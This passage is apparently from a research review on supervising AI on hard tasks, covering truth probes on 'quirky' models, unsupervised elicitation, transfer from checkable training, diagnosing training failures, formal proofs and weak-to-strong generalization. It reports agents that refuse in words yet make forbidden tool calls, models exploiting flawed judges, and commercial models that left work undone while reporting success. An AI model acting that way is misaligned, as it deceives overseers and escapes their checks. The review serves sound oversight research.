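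Researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Fine-tuning eight base models, with up to 12 billion weights, on each of 12 tasks produced 96 "quirky" models. The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could have learned to detect either the truth or the answer the model was about to give. These are the same for Alice but not for Bob, so the test resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator.

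The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's questions with correct labels scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which recovers about three quarters of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87.

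This is encouraging, because the probes mostly tracked the truth even though their training labels didn't require it. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Methods that need no labels did worse, recovering 54 per cent of the gap when they used only easy examples. When they could also use unlabelled hard examples, which is supposed to be their advantage, the figures fell to 15 and 36 per cent.

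However, the set-up made the truth relatively easy to find. Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, and fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers had taught each model to distinguish true from false on that task. A model that has never received correct answers to hard questions may not represent those answers as clearly.

### Less tidy data

Researchers usually test such methods on datasets where no feature stands out to the model more than truth, true and false statements are equally common, and every question has an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) introduces datasets that each lack one of these properties.

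The experiment compared two families of methods, easy-to-hard training and unsupervised elicitation. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on simple statements that one number is larger than another, then applied to much harder material. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and looks for structure in the model's own responses. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), for example, presents each claim twice, once marked true and once marked false, and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A related method, PCA, takes the direction along which the differences between the two versions' activations vary most. Bootstrapped prompting puts the model's own verdicts into the prompt as examples and repeats the process.

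The researchers also combined methods in two ways. They trained a probe on the easy labels and the CCS objective together, and they pooled 128 or 256 probes, weighting them by their agreement with one another or by their results on the easy task. For comparison, they gave some probes and prompts the correct labels. All the experiments used base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the models had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

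#### Features that stand out more than truth

For each arithmetic problem from GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model had to identify which of two solutions was correct. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it stands out more to the model.

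The problem was worse with naturally occurring features. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except the pooled PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. With comments from news sites, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness.

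CCS shows why the absence of labels is a problem here. Suppose a probe scores left-wing statements as true and right-wing ones as false. Its score for a claim reverses when the claim is marked false instead of true, so its answers are as consistent and confident as those of a probe that has found the truth. Both probes therefore satisfy the training objective equally well.

#### Unbalanced data

Someone who wants to detect malicious code will have mostly harmless examples to train on, and without labels won't know the exact proportion. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model because it trained only on number comparisons, not the unbalanced data, but it scored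 only 0.67 with the smaller model.

Even the 0.87 may partly reflect a quirk of the data. A weaker AI model wrote at least one command in 58 per cent of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the weaker model's style.

The arithmetic results were less uniform. CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every one was wrong. The researchers had expected both extremes to hurt performance. A developer who doesn't know what share of the training solutions are correct therefore can't easily predict whether an imbalance will make the results worse.

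#### Questions without an answer

The last dataset mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and opinions something in between. The researchers measured this with the ratio

½ · Var(G) / Var(X),

where Var(G) is the variance of the arithmetic scores and Var(X) is the variance of an equal mixture of arithmetic and political scores. Suppose the arithmetic scores are all +1 or −1, in equal numbers. If the political scores are also +1 or −1, the ratio is 0.5, so the method is as confident about opinions as about sums. If the political scores are +0.2 or −0.2, the ratio is about 0.96.

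No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the arithmetic. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Some other methods mainly learned to tell arithmetic from politics, partly because the mixture was so artificial.

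#### Why the failures can stay silent

No method avoided every problem. The easy-to-hard probe handled unbalanced data when the model was large, but it tracked political leaning instead of accuracy and was overconfident about opinions. The pooled PCA probes avoided the political mistake but did poorly on the unbalanced command sequences. Pooling and combining methods sometimes helped, but never on all three kinds of data.

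Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had kept an answer key. The methods are meant for situations without one, such as detecting illegal acts by an AI system that people would not notice. A developer would probably choose a method for its high score on a tidy benchmark, then apply it where something other than truth stands out. The method would still return confident, consistent verdicts, and people might not discover the mistake until it did serious harm.

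The study did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model, or models that reason before they answer, and either might do better. Its most useful result is therefore the set of conditions under which a method needs testing, which will remain useful after the scores are out of date.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Most current reinforcement learning for reasoning uses tasks with checkable results, so it matters a lot whether the benefits carry over to tasks without them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they largely will. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compares current reinforcement learning with early pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things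 nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by rough linear regression. Reinforcement learning began with math contests, moved on to code, and now covers many other tasks, and Amodei expects it to generalize in the same way.

Patel objects that stressing verification suggests a lack of faith in generalization. Amodei replies that models already generalize substantially from verifiable tasks to tasks that can't be verified, but still has a little doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

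The comparison with pre-training supports training on a wide range of tasks, but it is imperfect. All text comes with an exact training signal, the next word, so GPT-2 could train directly on nearly everything people write about. A collection of checkable tasks, however varied, leaves out the tasks that nobody can check, so the model has to generalize to those without any training signal from them.

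In reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues agree that models write well, but argue that this may reflect direct training more than generalization from mathematics and code, because most writing is easy to supervise. For tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, they distinguish the true task from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. For example, if the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

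Predicting the results of honesty experiments looks similar to designing them, and a model that predicts the results well may have learned a lot about how models behave. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, the model has learned only to predict the results of flawed tests. Without a reliable way to judge the experiments it designs, no one can confirm that its skill at prediction transfers to design.

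Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying proxies on tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, or on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Such tests would show which proxies work on problems whose answers somebody knows. Using those proxies on problems nobody can judge also requires either a theory that predicts how models generalize or a better way to evaluate the work.

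#### Experiments on transfer

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of training on checkable and open-ended tasks. Each run trained the base model Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, and only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward changed. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a check of the final answer or from a reward model that was not given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on a mathematics test (MATH500) and a coding test (HumanEval), and win rates on two chat benchmarks, all in per cent.

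| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

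Amodei is right that training on checkable tasks helps elsewhere. Training on checked mathematics alone produced 71 per cent of the gain that chat training produced on Arena-Hard, and 45 per cent of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. But broadening the checkable training from mathematics to many subjects added little, raising the two chat scores by 5.2 and 1.7 points. A similar model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects scored only 30.3 and 65.0.

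In the other direction, chat training with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics with checked answers did. The mathematics training was still slightly better on the hardest competition problems.

These results come from small models, and the starting model had no training in conversation, so some of the transfer may come from learning to give an orderly answer. An AI judge scored the chat benchmarks, and its preferences may resemble the reward model's, although the advantage of chat training remained after correcting for length and formatting. More importantly, ordinary chat is open-ended but fairly easy to judge, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of training improves answers that people and AI judges are bad at evaluating.

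Another approach is to design a checkable game that rewards the desired quality. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) introduces SpyRL, a detection game in which models write summaries or stories and then vote on the players' identities. The votes can be checked against the players' actual identities, even though the quality of a story is not a matter of fact. The trained model's stories beat those of the starting model and two other methods on every aspect of writing measured. This game is a training proxy in Bowkis and colleagues' sense. The researchers could validate it because people can compare stories, but they would have no such comparison for a safety assessment.

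Training on a wide range of tasks has worked well where the harder tasks can still be checked. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 coding tasks improved its results on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, whose projects are far longer than any training task. The model completed 5 of the 20 projects, up from 1 before training. The sample is small, but it is some evidence that training on shorter tasks can help with long ones. All six benchmarks have automatic checks, so the gains are not evidence about work that lacks them.

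### From conversation to action

Developers have trained models extensively to refuse harmful requests in conversation, but those refusals may not carry over to what the models do with tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared what six models wrote with what they did through tools, and counted a "gap" when a model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. The gap rate stayed below 10 per cent for five of the models, but for GPT-5.2 it was 21 per cent under neutral instructions and 28 per cent when the instructions encouraged tool use.

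A low rate of harmful actions in this test doesn't always mean good judgement, because a model can also avoid them by not using its tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude used no tools in 74 per cent of interactions, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.2. Still, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with a more direct comparison. Models that refused a prompt in a text-only setting committed far more violations when they received the same prompt with working tools.

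OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) examined how the effect of training weakens as test situations become less like the training data. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on 230,000 about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

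On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected: the one that had read about good behaviour came first and the one that had read about bad behaviour came last. In chat tests, those two did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the untreated copy. On one chat benchmark, the bad-behaviour copy did better than the good-behaviour copy. In agent tests, the three were indistinguishable on average. A developer who had used only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the training worked. The documents contained no scored outputs, so this is only indirect evidence about supervision signals, and a larger or more varied set of documents might have had a more lasting effect.

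*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that more refusal training can't close the gap. A model can learn to recognise harmful text because the harm is in the content. But whether an action is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and the paper argues that the text the model sees lacks this information. It concludes that developers should enforce limits outside the model by giving an agent only the permissions its task needs.

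External limits are sensible, but the claim that training can't help is too strong. Users often write down what an agent may do, and GPT-6 Astra's clean record in the test of unauthorised actions described earlier suggests that models can learn to respect those limits. The argument is more convincing when nobody has said what the agent may do. If a hospital clerk asks an agent to tidy up duplicate patient records, the agent can read the request and find the delete command, but it may have no way to learn whether the hospital allows the clerk to delete them.

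## Telling the explanations apart

Suppose the software company's model writes good short programs but poor hospital systems. Evaluator error, optimisation against a proxy, poor credit assignment and a wrongly learned rule could each cause this, and so could a lack of ability. The low score on hard tasks looks the same in every case. To find the cause, the company has to change one part of the training at a time and see whether the score changes.

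Each of these comparisons needs hard tasks whose true results the company can determine, such as large programs with an exhaustive test suite that the judge doesn't see.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct comparison is to keep the training tasks the same and replace the judge's scores with the true ones. If the results improve a lot, the judge's mistakes caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues did this by rewarding actual correctness, their models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

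A judge that is unreliable on hard tasks may have been unreliable from the start, or may have become so as the model learned to exploit it. Comparing the judge's accuracy on hard outputs from before and after training can help distinguish the two. But accuracy can also fall because training has removed the faults that were easy to spot, so a clearer sign of exploitation is that the judge's scores rise while true quality stalls or falls.

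To test for poor credit assignment, the company can keep the judge and shorten the tasks, so that each reward covers fewer steps. But shorter tasks are usually easier to solve and to check, so an improvement could have several causes. Adding true labels for each step is a cleaner test because the task stays the same. If the model learns much faster with these labels, the single final reward was slowing it down.

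If a model has learned the wrong rule, the remedy is to train it on hard tasks with true labels. For example, it may have learned to satisfy the examples in a request instead of doing what the user needs. Training on hard tasks penalises that rule, so a modest number of them may be enough to correct it. If the model lacks the skill, the same labels will help slowly or not at all.

For each explanation, the table gives the result we would expect if it were the only cause. "Gain" means better true results on hard tasks, except in the column on shorter tasks, where it means better results on the shorter tasks.

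| Cause | Judge's accuracy on hard outputs, before and after training | True scores replace the judge's | Same judge, shorter tasks | True step labels added | Training on hard tasks with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator error | Low, then low | Large gain | Gain if shorter work is easier to check | Gain | Large gain |
| Optimisation against a proxy | High, then low | Large gain | Little gain if the loophole remains | Gain | Large gain |
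| Poor credit assignment | High, then high | No gain | Large gain | Large gain | Little gain |
| Wrongly learned rule | High, then high | No gain | Little gain if the wrong rule still earns the reward | Little gain if the steps come from easy tasks | Large gain, perhaps quickly |
| Lack of ability | High, then high | No gain | Gain | Small or slow gain | Small or slow gain |

Poor credit assignment and lack of ability are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because only the step labels distinguish them. Even step labels can mislead, since a detailed set of correct steps may teach the model a skill it didn't have.

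The causes also combine. A model that rarely succeeds without a shortcut has more to gain from taking one, so lack of ability can lead it to exploit the proxy. Correcting the judge would then stop the exploitation but leave the model unable to do the task.

### When the model is not able enough

Models can fail on long tasks even when the reward has no flaw. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so it only had to execute simple steps.

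All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 per cent per turn to produce this result. Since the first turn was nearly perfect, accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on.

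To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. With only correct totals in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so the length of the text did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. The researchers call this effect of errors self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors. If so, some of what looks like lack of ability is a tendency learned in pre-training.

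Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Reasoning also let models do many more additions in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could do no more than six without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176.

Small improvements per step can therefore matter a great deal. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects a mistake, the length at which it succeeds with probability s is

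ln s / ln p.

If each step succeeds independently with 99 per cent accuracy, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model could complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

The experiment shows that a model's performance can drop as a task gets longer even when nobody has trained it on that task, so such a drop alone is not evidence of bad supervision. The experiment is weaker evidence about real projects, because Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long work, and they give a model no credit for noticing and repairing a mistake.

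Real projects also require planning, which this experiment removed. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 records of agents using GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. They lengthened tasks step by step in four settings, including websites and databases, and used an AI judge to classify the failures. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate. This doesn't contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose models didn't have to plan. But Wang, Bai and colleagues checked the AI judge against human annotators on only 40 records, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

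Another possibility is that the request doesn't contain enough information for any model to succeed. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. Suppose there are eight equally likely versions of the system the hospital might want, so that picking out the right one takes 3 bits of information. If the written request narrows them down to two, it supplies 2 bits, and the ceiling is 2/3. (This is a share of information, not of correct outputs, since a model could still guess right half the time.)

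Some of the missing information may be available, such as whether clerks are allowed to delete records. The rest may be a matter of taste, with no settled answer. A developer can test this explanation by adding the missing facts to the request without retraining the model. If the results improve, neither the reward nor the model's ability was the main obstacle.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

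Repeating the same task gives another kind of evidence. A model that has learned to exploit a particular flaw might fail in the same way each time, while one that makes execution mistakes might fail differently on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, which is squared bias plus variance. Suppose an agent writes a program that scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes in nine attempts out of ten, its average is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09, and the incoherence is 0.9. If it never passes, the variance and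 incoherence are both 0.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or task. In every setting, incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of these attempts were more incoherent than the shorter half but about as accurate.

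Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence rose slightly with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging is harder for an agent, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

RobertM's forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if nearly all of its error is variance, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also distinguishes bias due to lack of ability from bias due to a tendency to pursue something else. Either could explain the program that never passes its test, since the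 agent may be exploiting a loophole every time or may not know how to write the program.

In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the researchers accept that the word "coherence" caused confusion and suggest "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They defend the finding about length as extremely robust, and Hägele and colleagues also call it their most robust result in their revised blog post.

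*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but disputes what it shows about models. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so longer attempts would vary more because of the question itself. This is a good objection to the multiple-choice results, even those that compare attempts at the same question. It applies less clearly to the software repairs, where attempts with more actions also varied more in which tests they passed.

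The study fits well with self-conditioning. An early slip may make later mistakes in the same attempt more likely, but if the slip comes in a different place each time, the failures will differ between attempts. Neither study shows that flawed rewards are unimportant on long tasks. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets and believe that their rewards were not seriously misspecified. Where the training objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable.

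Consistency is only a partial guide to the cause, because a cheating model may use a shortcut on some attempts and not others, which would look like variance. The developer still has to look at what the model did when it failed.

### Formal proof as a contrast

In formal mathematics, the evaluator doesn't get worse as the work gets harder. A harder theorem may need a longer proof and more computing time, but the checker in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, applies the same rules to every line. Once people have confirmed that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

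In November 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that the number of edges one must follow to get from one corner of a polyhedron to another never exceeds some polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation and recalls that researchers disagreed about whether it was true. Their intuitions would have been a poor basis for judging the 57-page proof, but the proof assistant Lean could check it.

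OpenAI's model also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American reports that this proof has a Lean certificate too.

Results that lack a formal checker also show its value. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists papers that an internal OpenAI model wrote on theoretical computer science and related fields. Only some come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the results without them "could have issues". The model may have been just as capable when it wrote the papers without Lean proofs, but readers have to check those in the ordinary way. The division between checked and unchecked results is shifting, because models can increasingly translate existing proofs into formal ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)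 reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

These results show that people can accept very difficult work from an AI when they have a check that stays reliable. In training, such a checker largely removes evaluator error and leaves much less of a proxy to exploit. It doesn't remove the other causes of failure, and it gives no learning signal when every attempt at a theorem fails.

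The results also don't show that training on easy problems produced the ability. Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (2026) that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the Hirsch proof took, what it asked the model to do, or how far people steered it. The model may have trained on hard theorems with checked rewards, learned advanced methods from published mathematics, or searched through a vast number of attempts. OpenAI may also have used Lean only to check the finished proof. To test easy-to-hard generalization, researchers would train one copy of a model on easy theorems and another on hard ones, then give both the same new hard theorems and the same amount of computing.

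### How quickly "hard" goes out of date

A finding that a model is unable to do a task applies only to that model at that time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Human graders compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

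In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reported 41.3 per cent for that model, compared with 17.9 per cent for Fable 5.1 and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The low success rate in 2025 therefore did not show that training signals could not produce this kind of work. The later scores don't show what changed, though. Developers may have started with more capable models, used better rewards, trained on more projects of this kind, or done all of these.

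The projects are also easier to judge than much real work, because Mazeika and colleagues left out those that required contact with a client or a long wait for results. They report that graders agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy when nearly all the work is bad. Two graders who each accepted 2.5 per cent of the projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Now that four in ten projects pass, agreement would be a much better test of whether graders can tell good work from bad.

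### Applying the comparisons

The rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to a clear diagnosis. The share of new credit given in error rose during training when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but not when a better judge used the same rubrics. Optimisation against a proxy predicts this rise, although the judge's original errors gave the policy something to exploit. The experiments did not compare easy prompts with hard ones, so they can't show how much of a drop on hard tasks comes from this optimisation.

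Other cases fill in only part of the table. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models on short questions with known answers, which leaves little room for evaluator error, proxy exploitation or poor credit assignment. The gains they found could still have faded because the models learned a narrow rule or because they lacked the ability. In SpecBench, adding tests of combined features closed most of the gap on a database task but not on a compiler, so the main cause may differ even between tasks in one benchmark.

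Greenblatt describes commercial models that left difficult parts of tasks undone and reported success. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the graders or the models' limited ability caused this. Greenblatt suspects the graders, but results improved with a larger text limit, which suggests that limited ability was part of the cause. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to measure how often its graders overlooked missing work before training, then retrain a copy of the model with graders who check every part of the task.

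## Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

When nobody can grade a hard task well enough, developers can still train a capable model on a weaker supervisor's faulty labels and hope the model becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers call this result weak-to-strong generalization. If it were reliable, people could train models on tasks they grade poorly themselves.

### Performance Gap Recovered

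Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a way to study this with two AI models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor. The researchers train it on correct answers, then have it label new examples, mistakes included. They fine-tune a stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy of the strong model on the correct labels. Performance Gap Recovered is

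(student − weak supervisor) / (student trained on ground truth − weak supervisor).

In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that was right on 56.6 per cent of test images. The student, a much stronger vision model, scored 64.2 per cent after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent after training on correct ones. It therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points over AlexNet, a ratio of about 0.42. A ratio of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, 1 means that the wrong labels did no harm, and a negative value means that the student is worse than its supervisor. As with Supervision Gap Recovered, researchers need correct answers to calculate the ratio, so they can use it only on tasks that somebody can already mark.

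### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, mostly used base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The table shows the percentage of the gap recovered for three kinds of task.

| Task | Recovery with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language-classification tasks | Above 20, and often above 50 for the largest students | A confidence term in the training objective |
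| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40 when supervisor and student were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people preferred | About 10, and almost never above 20 | First training the student to continue the same conversations |

The poor result on the last task matters most for alignment, because reward models predict preferences. The extra training on conversations raised recovery on that task by 10 to 20 points. But Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy. They didn't train a policy against them, which could have exposed further errors.

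Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for every disagreement with a label, whereas the confidence term rewards it for being confident in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. It was slightly harmful for small students, which is consistent with the idea that a student should overrule its supervisor only when its own answers are better.

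### Knowledge or imitation

To fit a weak supervisor's labels, a student can either answer from what it learned in pre-training or learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones, as the human simulator in the diamond example does. Which approach fits the labels better depends on how predictable the supervisor's mistakes are.

If a supervisor's mistakes are random, a model trained on its labels does best by learning to give the correct answer, because no other rule can be expected to match the labels better. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, the model can match more labels by learning the mistakes too. Suppose the supervisor mislabels exactly the longest 30 per cent of answers. A model that always labels correctly will match 70 per cent of the supervisor's labels, while one that labels correctly except on those long answers can match all of them.

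Burns and colleagues created sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When they flipped labels at random, students could become much more accurate than the labels. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, students quickly learned the errors. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's label to every prompt, so that the student only had to copy it. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

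The mistakes of real weak models fell in between. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then declined before it had seen every training example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 more points on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but the researchers give two reasons it may not hold for human supervisors. First, a very capable model trained on human writing will probably be good at predicting what people think, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. Second, the tests may have been too easy, because the students had probably read good human answers to similar questions during pre-training. Knowledge that no human has written down could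 be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses the second concern, because its student had seen no classification labels before training.

Human supervisors will tend to be right on easy examples and wrong on hard ones, and a student model could learn this systematic pattern. Removing the hard examples may not solve this problem. When Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on the hardest puzzles than they had before training.

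### What two theories assume

Two theory papers from May 2026 try to explain why pre-training lets a student benefit from bad labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a simplified model in which each input is a long list of numbers and the right answer depends on one weighted sum of them. The student has to learn the weights. Pre-training gives it a starting guess, which is the direction in which unlabelled data varies most. The paper assumes that this direction is close to the direction of the correct weights.

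If the student starts from random weights instead, it learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. This holds for a class of difficult tasks, when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the length of the input. If the student starts close enough to the truth and the supervisor isn't too biased, its expected squared distance from the truth has an upper bound that shrinks towards a floor. Part of that floor is

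2φ²/μ²,

where φ limits how far the supervisor's bias can distort each training step on average, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. Doubling φ quadruples this part of the floor, and extra labels don't remove it. The bound limits the student's error, but it doesn't by itself show that the supervisor's error is larger.

Yao and colleagues also took 471 snapshots of two language models during pre-training and trained each snapshot on preference labels from a smaller model. The two models had about 7 billion weights each, and the supervisor had about 1 billion. The earliest snapshots did worse than the supervisor. Later ones did better than it, and then performance levelled off. This fits the theory, but a model at the start of pre-training would probably do badly even with correct labels.

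*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses small two-layer networks. It assumes that pre-training has narrowed each task to s directions and that the supervisor has already learned the task almost correctly. It proves that the student then needs roughly s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and largely keeps its other skills. If s is 100, the student needs about 1,000 examples, however long the full input is. But the guaranteed limit on the student's error depends partly on the supervisor's own error. The proof therefore explains how a supervisor can bring out knowledge the student nearly has with few examples, but it explains less about how the student could surpass the supervisor. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data.

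Both papers assume that pre-training has brought the student close to the right answer. On a hard task that nobody can check, a developer would still need to find out whether it has.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

People who supervise advanced AI will often have to judge work unlike anything they learned from. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines one version of this problem. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may rely on the background to identify the animal. Some examples break this pattern, such as cows in deserts. Let η_ℓ be the share of such examples in the supervisor's training data, and η_u their share in the data it labels for the student.

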